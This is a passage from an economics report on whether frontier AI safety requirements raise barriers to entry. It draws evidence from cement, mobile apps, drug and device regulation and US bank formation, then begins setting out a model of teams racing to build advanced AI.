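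Neither argument supports every safety floor. Ronnen's result holds only while the floor is low enough for the weaker firm to stay in the market. Leland warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high. His argument also requires that buyers care about what the floor protects. A hospital or a bank may well buy more AI services if the law guarantees that the services are reliable. But testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mainly protects people who aren't customers, and customers may not pay more for a model that has passed. Requiring such tests could still be worthwhile, but there is less reason to expect the requirement to enlarge the market enough to cover its cost.

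### Evidence from cement and mobile apps

The American cement industry is a good test of the entry model because cement is expensive to transport and each region is a small market with few producers. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, examined the effects of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments required all plants to obtain operating permits, and new plants also had to pass a demanding environmental certification. The final limits on the newly regulated pollutants did not come for another twelve years, so the cost of producing a tonne of cement hardly changed. This made it easier to isolate the effect on the cost of entry.

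Ryan collected data on regional markets from 1980 to 1999. Entry costs don't appear in such data, so he inferred them from what firms did. If a market looks profitable and nobody builds a plant there, entry must be expensive. He estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. Firms opened 15 plants in the years before the amendments and four afterwards. Closures also fell, from 51 to six, so the drop in entry was not part of a general exit from the industry.

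He then simulated a typical regional market over 200 periods, starting with two incumbents and two possible entrants. The market had four firms in 132 of the periods with the old entry costs and in 78 with the new ones. The average number of firms fell from about 3.6 to 3.3, and prices rose by one or two per cent. Over the whole simulation the largest incumbent gained $33 million in profit, several times the $5 million to $10 million that the industry estimated for an operating permit. Incumbents were the only producers who gained. In a market that started with no firms, producers' profits fell because every firm had to pay the higher entry cost.

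These estimates are imprecise. The simulated fall of about 50 in the number of periods with four firms has a standard error of 27. The study also compares the years before and after 1990, so its estimates may include the effects of changes other than the law. Industry sources put the cost of certifying a new plant at $5 million to $10 million, yet the estimated entry cost rose by about $40 million. Perhaps certification brought delays and risks that cost far more than the reports, or perhaps building a plant became more expensive for unrelated reasons. Cement prices recovered by a fifth between 1993 and 1998, which supports Ryan's interpretation because higher prices should have attracted new firms. His calculation leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, so it doesn't show that the law was a mistake.

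Mobile apps are a very different market, with millions of tiny products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. They estimated that the loss of new apps would reduce the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

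The figure for disappearing apps is doubtful. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, a critique from the University of Oxford, point out that Google was removing apps from its store at the same time. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, well before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and it had seen a similar decline before then.

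The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's policies. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods discouraged developers, but Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, where those policies don't apply. Entry began to fall before May 2018 in both stores. This fits the entry model, because a developer who knows that a costly rule is coming has less reason to start work on an app. But an industry-wide slowdown would look much the same, and the study can't rule one out. It has no unaffected group of apps for comparison, since the law covers any developer with users in the EU.

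Janßen and colleagues' 2019 survey of 650 German developers avoids the problem of Google's clear-out. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. These figures are lower than those from the store data, although they leave out developers who had gone out of business or had never started.

An app can cost very little to make, so even a few days of legal advice can raise the cost of entry by a large percentage. The privacy law also reduced revenue. In the survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising said they earned less. The measured fall in entry therefore reflects both a higher F and a lower S. A frontier safety rule would mostly raise F, and by a much smaller percentage.

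Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged future successes along with future failures. The entry model misses this effect because it assumes that a firm knows what it will earn, so the only firms that stay out are those that would barely have made a profit. If the success of AI start-ups is as hard to predict as that of apps, a barrier that deters only a few start-ups could still deter one that would have caught up with the leaders.

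### Which firms pay the most

The broadest American study found that the smallest firms do not always bear the heaviest burden relative to their size, which is the pattern that fixed costs suggest. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used government survey data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They judged which of 19,636 job tasks involve complying with regulations, then calculated the share of each firm's wages spent on those tasks. The average was 1.34% on their strictest definition.

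The share was highest in firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The pattern persisted when Trebbi and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they added the cost of equipment.

The study found two explanations for why the share spent on compliance rises with firm size and then falls. Many American rules exempt small firms or impose weaker requirements on them, so firms must comply with more rules as they grow. Above about 500 employees, firms can afford compliance specialists who do the work more efficiently, and the share falls. The study found no evidence that lenient enforcement explains the low costs of small firms. Regulators can therefore avoid placing a heavy burden on the smallest firms, but the exemptions may shift the worst of it to medium-sized ones. An AI start-up with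 a few hundred employees could bear that burden if it is too large for an exemption and too small to spread the cost.

The study measures what existing firms pay every year, which is only part of what a newcomer has to consider. Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up compliance systems, and that it leaves out investments firms give up because of regulatory risk. They cite Ryan's cement study as a case where such omissions matter a great deal. The data also exclude firms that never opened because of these costs, since those firms have no wage bill.

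## Pharmaceuticals: testing requirements and who develops drugs

In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that a new medicine works before selling it. This requirement is probably the closest precedent for a costly test that every developer must pass before release, and economists have studied how it affected large and small companies.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had checked new drugs for safety since 1938, but a company could start selling a drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days, or 180 if it extended the review. Congress tightened the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old rules, but the manufacturer had given it to about 1,200 American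 doctors. The public outcry helped pass a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had originally aimed at high prices and exaggerated advertising.

Under the Kefauver-Harris amendments, a company must show through controlled studies that a drug is effective as well as safe. Before testing the drug on people, the company must give the FDA its animal test results and a plan for the trials, and the agency can stop a trial at any point. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* also lists factory inspections and control over prescription-drug advertising among the agency's new powers.

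It soon became slower, more expensive and riskier to bring a drug to market. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), put the FDA's average review time at seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. They cite an estimate that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. In the 1950s about a third of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the early 1970s fewer than a tenth did.

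The law also had a clear benefit. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective.

### How many new drugs the law prevented

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a formula not previously sold. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

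Peltzman built a model to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. In it, companies judge the future size of the market from recent prescriptions and spending on doctors, then decide how many drug formulas they want to have available. Each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between that number and the number they already have. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and extended it to the years after the law. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the entire difference to the law. He also estimated that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

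The weak point of Peltzman's analysis is the forecast, which assumes that only demand could have changed. Grabowski and colleagues point out that chemists may have already found the drugs that were easiest to find in the 1950s. Better methods of detecting side effects would have made testing more expensive even without the law. Thalidomide also made doctors and companies wary of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that introductions would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Changes in the market account for that drop in Peltzman's model, but the model rests on only 15 annual observations.

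The FDA's initial objection was that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Peltzman's evidence from hospitals and medical experts suggests otherwise, since it puts the share of ineffective new chemical entities below 10% both before and after 1962. The FDA found that a third of the older drugs didn't work, but the two figures could both be right because Peltzman's leaves out combinations and copies of existing drugs, which made up most new products before 1962.

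Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to estimate what would have happened without the American law. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. If chemists were running out of easy discoveries, or if thalidomide had made everyone cautious, British research should have become less productive too. They compared the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this number fell roughly sixfold in the United States, from 0.232 to 0.039, and roughly threefold in Britain, from 0.408 to 0.144.

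If American research would otherwise have declined as much as British research, the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. More detailed estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3. Regulation accounts for more than a third of the total increase in cost, so causes left out of Peltzman's forecast could account for much of the rest.

Britain's later requirement for proof of efficacy provided a test of the same explanation. After it took effect, British research output per dollar fell by 58% between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, compared with 26% in the United States. The British figures from before the American law cover only two years, so the starting point is uncertain. The comparison probably also understates the American law's effect, because British companies sold drugs in America and the law raised their costs too.

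### What happened to small companies

A higher cost per drug doesn't by itself show that small companies suffered more than large ones. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) examined which companies introduced the new drugs.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
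| Four largest companies' share of new drugs, by sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of innovating companies fell by more than half, but that exaggerates the damage. A company that introduced nothing for five years might still have been in business, and fewer new drugs inevitably meant fewer companies introducing one. The four largest companies' share of new drugs is better evidence. Until 1966 it was roughly proportional to their size, and in the next five years it was almost twice what their size would predict. A delayed effect makes sense for products that take years to develop, although with only 76 drugs in the last period, a few bestsellers could have shifted the share considerably.

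Grabowski and Vernon suggest that large companies coped better with testing requirements partly because they operated in several countries. They could sell a drug abroad while waiting for American approval, and use foreign trials to decide which drugs were worth testing again at home. In the early 1960s, nearly all American discoveries sold in Britain had reached the American market first or in the same year. By 1972–74, about two-thirds had reached Britain first or had not reached the American market at all. American law also prohibited companies from exporting unapproved drugs, so selling them abroad required a foreign factory, which small companies rarely had.

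*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990), the key study on barriers to entry, again used Britain for comparison but separated American companies by the size of their research budgets. Regulation severely reduced the research productivity of the smaller companies. The largest lost only a little, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research. According to Thomas, most of the lost drugs would have been close substitutes for existing ones, which would have taken sales from the large companies. The incumbents gained from a costly rule that they also had to follow, as the entry model predicts when the cost is high enough to keep rivals out.

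Large companies also received faster approvals. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It used data on lobbying budgets to test whether political influence explained the advantage, and found no consistent sign that it did. Two other causes explained up to 70% of the advantage. Officials already knew the large companies from earlier applications, which alone accounted for 30 to 55% of the advantage. Large companies were also more often among the first to submit a drug for a disease, when patients pressed hardest for a quick approval. A regulator can therefore favour incumbents without corruption or lobbying, because it takes longer to trust a company it has never dealt with.

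### How small companies came back

Small companies now do much of the industry's research. *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Congressional Budget Office, 2021) found that companies with annual revenues below $500 million accounted for more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs in phase III trials, the last and largest stage of human testing. Companies with revenues above $1 billion had started only about 20% of them. But large companies still accounted for more than half of the new drugs approved since 2009, while companies with revenues below $100 million had developed about a third.

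Many small companies don't plan to pay for the whole process. Carpenter and colleagues describe how one company may discover a drug and license it to another for trials, in return for an initial payment and more as the drug passes each stage. A third company may then sell it. Large companies also buy small ones.

This division of labour works because large companies can spread the risk. Suppose the final trials of a drug cost $200 million and half of all drugs fail them. A start-up with one drug has an even chance of losing everything. A company with ten such drugs can expect about five to succeed, and the chance that all ten will fail is about one in a thousand. It can therefore offer the start-up a price for its drug that leaves both better off.

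Licensing only partly explains the recovery. From the late 1970s, genetic engineering, venture capital and new rules on university patents also made it easier to start a drug company. A start-up that sells its drug to an incumbent can stay in business as an inventor without ever competing in the market for finished drugs. The testing requirements may leave hundreds of companies doing research while only a few dozen can afford to bring drugs to market regularly.

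Researchers disagree about how much it costs to develop a drug. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated $2.6 billion per approved drug, using confidential data from ten companies. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public accounts instead and estimated a median of about $1 billion, though small companies are overrepresented in their sample because large ones rarely publish the cost of a single drug. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024) put the average direct cost of one successful drug at $173 million. Adding the cost of failed drugs raises that to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million. Much of the public argument is about whether to count this forgone return, which makes up nearly half of the $2.6 billion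 estimate.

The FDA reduces or waives some fees for small companies. Its fee to review a new drug application with clinical data is about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and it waives the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees and no drug on the market. For medical devices, companies with sales of up to $100 million pay reduced fees, and those with sales of up to $30 million pay nothing for their first application to sell a high-risk device. The drug waiver helps a company that is short of cash just before its first sale. But $4.7 million is about half a per cent of $879 million, and the company still has to pay for the trials.

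Lowering regulatory barriers can make more difference where the product is cheap to develop. Generic drugs are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, so they need no new discovery. *Peltzman Revisited* studies the period after Congress renewed the generic-drug fee programme in 2017, when lower barriers to manufacturing were followed by significantly more entry and lower prices. It estimates that cheaper copies also discouraged research into new drugs, but that the benefit to consumers from competition outweighed this loss.

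### A monopoly from a one-week trial

Even a cheap test can remove competitors, as happened with colchicine. Doctors had used the drug against gout for centuries, and several American companies sold it without formal approval because it was older than the modern drug laws. In 2006 the FDA started its Unapproved Drugs Initiative to bring such medicines under the normal rules. URL Pharma then ran a one-week trial with 185 patients. *Incentives for Drug Development* (Kesselheim and Solomon, 2010) reports that the price rose from $0.09 to $4.85 a pill after the FDA approved URL Pharma's version in 2009.

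The trial was far too small to explain a price more than 50 times as high. The law rewarded URL Pharma for the testing with three years of exclusive rights for acute gout and seven for a rare inherited fever. URL Pharma sued its rivals, and in 2010 the FDA ordered the remaining unapproved versions off the market. The tests produced useful information about safer doses and a dangerous interaction with an antibiotic. But the monopoly came from the exclusive rights and the ban on unapproved versions, and URL Pharma was not one of the largest drug companies.

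### Medical devices

The United States began to regulate medical devices much more strictly in 1976. ITIF's (2011) review of research on regulation and innovation describes a study of young companies whose output fell sharply after the change and began to recover four years later. The study attributes the recovery to managers learning to work under the new rules. A company that ran out of money in the first three years would not have benefited from this learning.

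*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 34% (about seven months) longer than later entrants, probably because regulators hadn't yet decided how to test the device. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, found that the first drugs for a disease had an advantage. Approval times for devices were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but they fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they couldn't afford the wait. The cost of entry came partly from unclear rules, so the regulator could reduce it without lowering the standard.

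In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA lowered its requirements for some medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk and sometimes moves a type of device to a class with lighter requirements. Rogers compared the devices that moved with similar ones that didn't. After a move, more companies entered, especially small and inexperienced ones, and they produced more and better inventions. The prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell.

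Safety did not measurably worsen, and for some devices the rate of serious injuries and deaths fell. Rogers suggests that fear of lawsuits explains this. Federal approval protects the makers of the highest-risk devices from many claims under state law, and they lose that protection when the device moves to a lower class. The result shows that a strict test can protect incumbents without making the product safer, particularly if passing it also protects them from lawsuits. However, the FDA presumably reclassifies devices that it already considers fairly safe, so the result doesn't show that it could relax the rules for the most dangerous ones.

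### How far the comparison applies to AI

The two industries differ mainly in how much testing costs relative to the rest of the investment. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that human trials account for about 69% of the direct cost of a new drug. For the largest AI models, the published estimates put testing and paperwork at less than 2% of the investment. In the entry model, doubling the cost of entry would cut the number of firms from five to three, while adding 1 or 2% would usually remove none.

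The costs also come in a different order. A drug start-up can discover a promising compound cheaply and sell it before the expensive trials begin. An AI start-up has to pay for training before it has a finished model to test, so licensing the model to a larger company wouldn't solve its main problem, which is raising enough money for training. If testing did become very expensive, a start-up might hand its finished model to a large company to test and release. The start-up would stay in business, but the large company would decide when the model was ready.

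Patents help drug companies recover the cost of long tests, because a successful drug can earn monopoly profits for years. They also let a start-up show its compound to a potential buyer who can't legally copy it. AI developers rely mostly on secrecy and speed. Open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading models, so AI developers would have much less time than drug companies to recover the cost of a long test, and a delay that a drug company could survive might make a model worthless.

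Some rule changes would make AI more like pharmaceuticals. One is requiring government approval before release, as some proposals for an FDA-like agency would, especially if the agency often refused approval and hadn't published its standards. Another is requiring tests with human participants. For example, to learn whether a model helps untrained users make a biological weapon, researchers may have to watch volunteers attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work for weeks or months. Repeating such a trial for every model would cost a developer much more than today's automated tests do.

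If approval took 27 months, as drug reviews did after 1967, the start-up with $1 billion to last two years would run out of money about three months before it could sell anything.

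## Banking: compliance costs and the disappearance of new banks

New bank formation in the United States has not recovered since the financial crisis of 2007–08, whereas small drug companies found a way back after the testing requirements of 1962. In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) count an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006 and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. No new banks opened in 2012, one opened in 2013 (the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania, which serves the Amish), and nine opened in 2023.

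New rules are an obvious possible cause of the lack of new banks. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, in July 2010. Between 2008 and 2019, regulators adopted 157 rules and programmes that applied to small local banks, or one every 28 days, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. At Janet Yellen's 2013 confirmation hearing as chair of the Federal Reserve, Senator Pat Toomey attributed the lack of new banks to regulation.

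The lack of new banks also accounts for most of the fall in the total number of banks. From 2007 to 2013, the number of independent commercial banks fell by 836, or 14%, and the number with less than $50 million in assets fell by 41%. *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry* (McCord and Prescott, 2014) found that banks failed or sold themselves to rivals at about the same overall rate as before the crisis, but hardly any new ones opened. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) estimated that the total would have fallen by only 269 if new banks had opened at a more typical rate.

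### What compliance costs a small bank

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) asks small banks every year what they spend on compliance, so banking has better data on compliance costs by firm size than most industries. In the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), Dahl, Meyer and Neely analysed the answers of 469 banks for 2014. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their running costs excluding interest. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%. More than 60% of compliance spending went on staff.

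Compliance is only partly a fixed cost in these figures. The larger banks' running costs were about 33 times those of the smallest banks, and their compliance costs were 11 times as high. If every bank had paid the same amount for compliance, its share of running costs would have fallen by a factor of 33 between the smallest banks and the larger ones, instead of three. Government examiners tended to rate the larger banks' management more highly, so these banks did not save money by complying badly.

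Small banks may have exaggerated their costs, because they would benefit from lighter rules, and the banks that answered the survey may not be typical. A follow-up study of the answers for 2014 to 2016, described in CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, found a narrower gap. The smallest banks spent nearly 10% of their running costs on compliance, while those with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent just over 5%.

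The latest breakdown by size comes from Siems (2025), a CSBS working paper on the surveys from 2015 to 2024. It sorts the banks into four groups by assets and estimates how much of each type of expense goes on compliance. Independent Banker's *CSBS* (2025) gives these ranges for the ten years:

| Type of expense | Compliance share, smallest banks | Compliance share, largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 11–15.5% | 6–10% |
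| Data processing | 16.5–22% | 10–14% |
| Consulting | 50–64% | 19–30% |

The "largest banks" in the table are still community banks, a category that normally ends at $10 billion in assets, so the table doesn't compare small banks with national ones. Its pattern also differs from that of American industry as a whole, where Trebbi and colleagues found that medium-sized firms spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. Perhaps exemptions help the smallest banks less than they help small firms in other industries, because even a tiny bank holds insured deposits and has to check its customers for money laundering.

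Compliance is a considerable cost for someone thinking of opening a bank. State supervisors' estimates suggest that a new bank in 2010 typically needed about $7.5 million in initial capital. To give investors a return of 10% a year, it would have to earn $750,000 annually. A compliance bill of $163,800 equals more than a fifth of that. The typical state application fee, by comparison, was only $3,000.

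But banks had to comply with many rules before the crisis, so compliance costs could explain the collapse in entry only if they rose. CSBS began its surveys in 2014, too late to measure such a rise. McCord and colleagues cite a survey by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, in which the median number of compliance employees at small banks rose from one to two in the three years after Dodd-Frank. Yet small banks' running costs did not rise significantly relative to their assets between 2007 and 2013, though a fall in other costs may have hidden the increase in compliance costs.

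### New rules or low interest rates

The main rival explanation, from Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich (2014) in *Where Are All the New Banks*, is that falling interest rates hurt new banks more than established ones. A bank earns much of its income from its *interest margin*, the difference between the interest it receives from borrowers and the interest it pays depositors. When rates fall, an established bank still earns the higher rates on its old loans, but a new bank has no such loans and keeps about a fifth of its assets in overnight funds while it looks for borrowers.

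New banks therefore depend heavily on the federal funds rate, the overnight rate the Federal Reserve controls. From 1984 to 2013, the correlation between this rate and the typical interest margin was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established ones. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve kept the rate near zero for years, while a weak economy reduced demand for loans.

Adams and Gramlich built a statistical model of where and when new banks open, using data on about 3,100 counties. One version uses data starting in 1976, and the other uses data starting in 1999. Both predict entry from the federal funds rate and local conditions such as population and income, and the 1999 version adds unemployment and residents' credit records. The model also includes a variable for each major banking law that switches on when the law passes. The 2010 variable captures the effect of Dodd-Frank, along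 with anything else that changed around then and that the model doesn't measure separately.

They then used the model to predict how many banks would have opened if only the economy had changed, and how many if only whatever the 2010 variable captures had changed. The table shows the results for the version that starts in 1999. The bottom-right figure is the actual number for 2013, and the others are predictions.

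| New banks in a year | Without the 2010 change | With the 2010 change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of 2006 | 136 | 9 |
| Economy of 2013 | 34 | 1 |

The weaker economy and lower interest rates alone reduce entry by 75%, from 136 banks to 34. Adams and Gramlich conclude that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened without any new rules.

The 2010 change alone reduces entry from 136 to nine, a fall of 94%, so the other quarter should not be read as the share due to regulation. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because many potential founders had two reasons to stay out, either of which would have been enough. Within the 94%, the model can't separate the effect of Dodd-Frank from the effects of near-zero interest rates and a greater fear of risk, which arrived at about the same time. Adams and Gramlich estimate that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from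 0 to 93% of the decline.

Even the 75% figure depends on how the model treats interest rates. The main version uses the logarithm of the rate, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect as a fall from 10% to 1%. To find a lower bound, Adams and Gramlich also tried versions in which each percentage point counts equally, and in those the economy and interest rates explain only 27 to 52% of the decline.

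New banks face higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations in their first years, and in 2009 the FDIC extended this period from three years to seven. Some in the industry blamed the extension for the lack of new banks. But established banks, which it didn't affect, also sharply reduced their expansion into new areas. Something else must have discouraged the established banks, either the economy or rules that applied to all banks, such as those on mortgages.

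### After interest rates rose

McCord and colleagues doubted that low interest rates were the whole explanation. Banks' interest income after the crisis was similar to its level after the 2001 recession and higher than after the 1981–82 recession, yet far more banks opened in those earlier recoveries. The researchers reasoned that if low rates were to blame, more banks should open once the Federal Reserve raised rates.

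The Federal Reserve has since raised interest rates, but entry has barely increased. In July 2023 the federal funds rate reached 5.25 to 5.5%, about as high as in 2006, when 145 banks opened. Small banks' operating income rose markedly, but only nine banks opened in 2023. The FDIC had also returned to a three-year period of closer supervision for new banks in 2016. Low rates may have stopped new banks from opening after the crisis, but they can't explain why so few opened in 2023.

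Jones and colleagues think technology is the main cause of the decline in new banks. A bank used to need a branch in every town it served, which left room for new banks in places the large ones had not reached. Customers can now use a distant bank online, and large banks can spread the cost of a good app over millions of people. In their model of annual entry from 1960 to 2023, an increase of one standard deviation in national investment in information technology reduces entry by 88 banks a year, starting from average conditions.

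The study measures regulation partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A typical increase in pages reduces entry by 34 banks a year, and a typical increase in new banks' initial capital reduces it by 57. Regulators demand more capital when they become stricter, so part of the second reduction is also due to regulation. Because the model multiplies the effects instead of adding them, the two increases together would reduce entry by about 80 banks a year, nearly as much as technology does.

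None of these estimates is very secure. Investment in information technology has grown for sixty years, so its estimated effect may reflect anything else that changed gradually over that time. The Federal Register covers the whole economy, including industries unrelated to banking. The estimated effect of regulation also shrinks when Jones and colleagues measure technology by digital banking use, and grows when they measure it by internet access.

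Lighter regulation would probably bring back only a few banks. Under the conditions of 2023, the model predicts 16 new banks a year. The article gives two different figures for the gain from a typical reduction in both pages of regulation and initial capital, 13 banks and five or six. The separate effects it reports, four banks and seven, add up to 11, which is closer to the larger figure. Even 13 more banks would leave entry far below its old level, and more new banks would fail if they started with less capital.

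### Fewer banks since the 1980s

The number of banks began to fall long before the 2008 financial crisis. From 1960 to 1980 the United States had between 12,000 and 13,000 independent banks, largely because the law prevented banks from opening branches in other states and sometimes within their own. States began to relax these limits in the 1970s, and Congress removed most of the rest in 1994. Stronger banks bought weaker ones, and by 2000 fewer than 7,000 remained. The country lost at least 5,000 banks in those twenty years, several times as many as it lost between 2007 and 2013.

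But founders kept opening new banks throughout those years. The number of new banks fell below 30 a year in 1993 and 1994 but soon recovered. In each business cycle before the crisis, new banks peaked at around 2.5% of all banks. The long consolidation explains why there are fewer banks, but not why new ones suddenly stopped appearing.

Compliance costs may still speed up consolidation by encouraging small banks to sell. In a survey from the late 2010s described by Banking Exchange, 85% of bankers said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their bank. In the CSBS (2025) survey, 12% of banks had received and seriously considered an offer, twice the share of a year earlier, and they gave a lack of economies of scale as the main reason. But regulation had fallen from roughly joint first to sixth among the external risks that worried bankers, and interest margins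 now came first.

Regulation probably discouraged some people from starting banks, since compliance can take a large share of a new bank's expected profit. No study has separated that effect from everything else that happened after 2008.

### Banks that stop growing at the threshold

Researchers can infer the cost of a rule from how banks behave, without asking them. Dodd-Frank imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further ones above $50 billion. A bank just below a threshold can avoid the extra cost by not growing. If many banks do this, there will be unusually many just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call *bunching*.

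Suppose every extra $100 million in assets earns a bank $1 million a year, and the rules that start at $10 billion cost $5 million a year. A bank that would otherwise grow to $10.3 billion gives up $3 million by staying just below the threshold but saves $5 million, so it stays below. A bank that would grow to $10.8 billion would give up $8 million, so it crosses. At $10.5 billion, a bank does equally well either way. An economist who doesn't know what the rules cost can see that there are no banks between $10 billion and $10.5 billion. At $1 million a year for every $100 million in assets, that $500 million gap implies that the rules cost $5 million a year.

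Real banks don't leave such a clean gap, because they grow at different speeds and can't control their size exactly. Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, therefore modelled how banks choose their size and estimated the regulatory cost that best explains the distortion around the thresholds. They found that Dodd-Frank's costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. This is a reason to treat surveys of compliance costs with caution, although most of the banks in the CSBS surveys are far smaller than the ones near these thresholds.

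The method measures only the rules that begin at a threshold. The average new bank between 1994 and 2013 had $33 million in assets and would have had to grow 300-fold to reach $10 billion, so the requirements for large banks are very unlikely to have deterred its founders.

### Entry and thresholds in AI

If Congress passed a safety floor for frontier AI developers in 2027 and no new company reached the frontier in the next three years, critics would blame the floor, just as Toomey blamed banking regulation. But more expensive computing power, or investors losing patience with unprofitable AI companies, could each be enough to keep newcomers out. The evidence would be even weaker than in banking, where the annual number of new banks fell by more than a hundred, because the same three AI companies led in both 2023 and 2026 without a federal floor.

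More detailed data would not necessarily help. Adams and Gramlich had figures for thousands of counties, but Dodd-Frank applied to all of them at once, so they had no unaffected counties for comparison. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois take effect at different times, but this may not provide a comparison group either, because a developer that sells its model throughout the country has to follow all three, wherever it is based.

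A threshold based on training computation could also lead developers to keep their models just below it. With only five to ten American companies at the frontier, a cluster of such models would be hard to distinguish from chance, so it would be weak evidence that the rule is expensive. The absence of a cluster would not prove that the rule is cheap either, because a developer might cross the threshold even if compliance were very expensive. A developer that stops at the threshold may fall behind its rivals for good, whereas a bank that stays at $9.9 billion in assets gives up a little profit.

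## Does a smaller field race less?

A safety floor that drives companies out of AI or keeps new ones from starting calms the race only if the remaining companies then have less reason to cut corners. The industry offers little evidence on this because the same three companies have led since 2023. Most of what is known comes from mathematical models of AI races and experiments in which people play simplified versions of them.

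### The original model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

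A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins and its AI causes no disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting safety. If μ is 1, the least capable team can draw level with the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other takes every precaution. If μ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap between them, so the more capable team usually wins.

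Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

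s = μ / (e × n)

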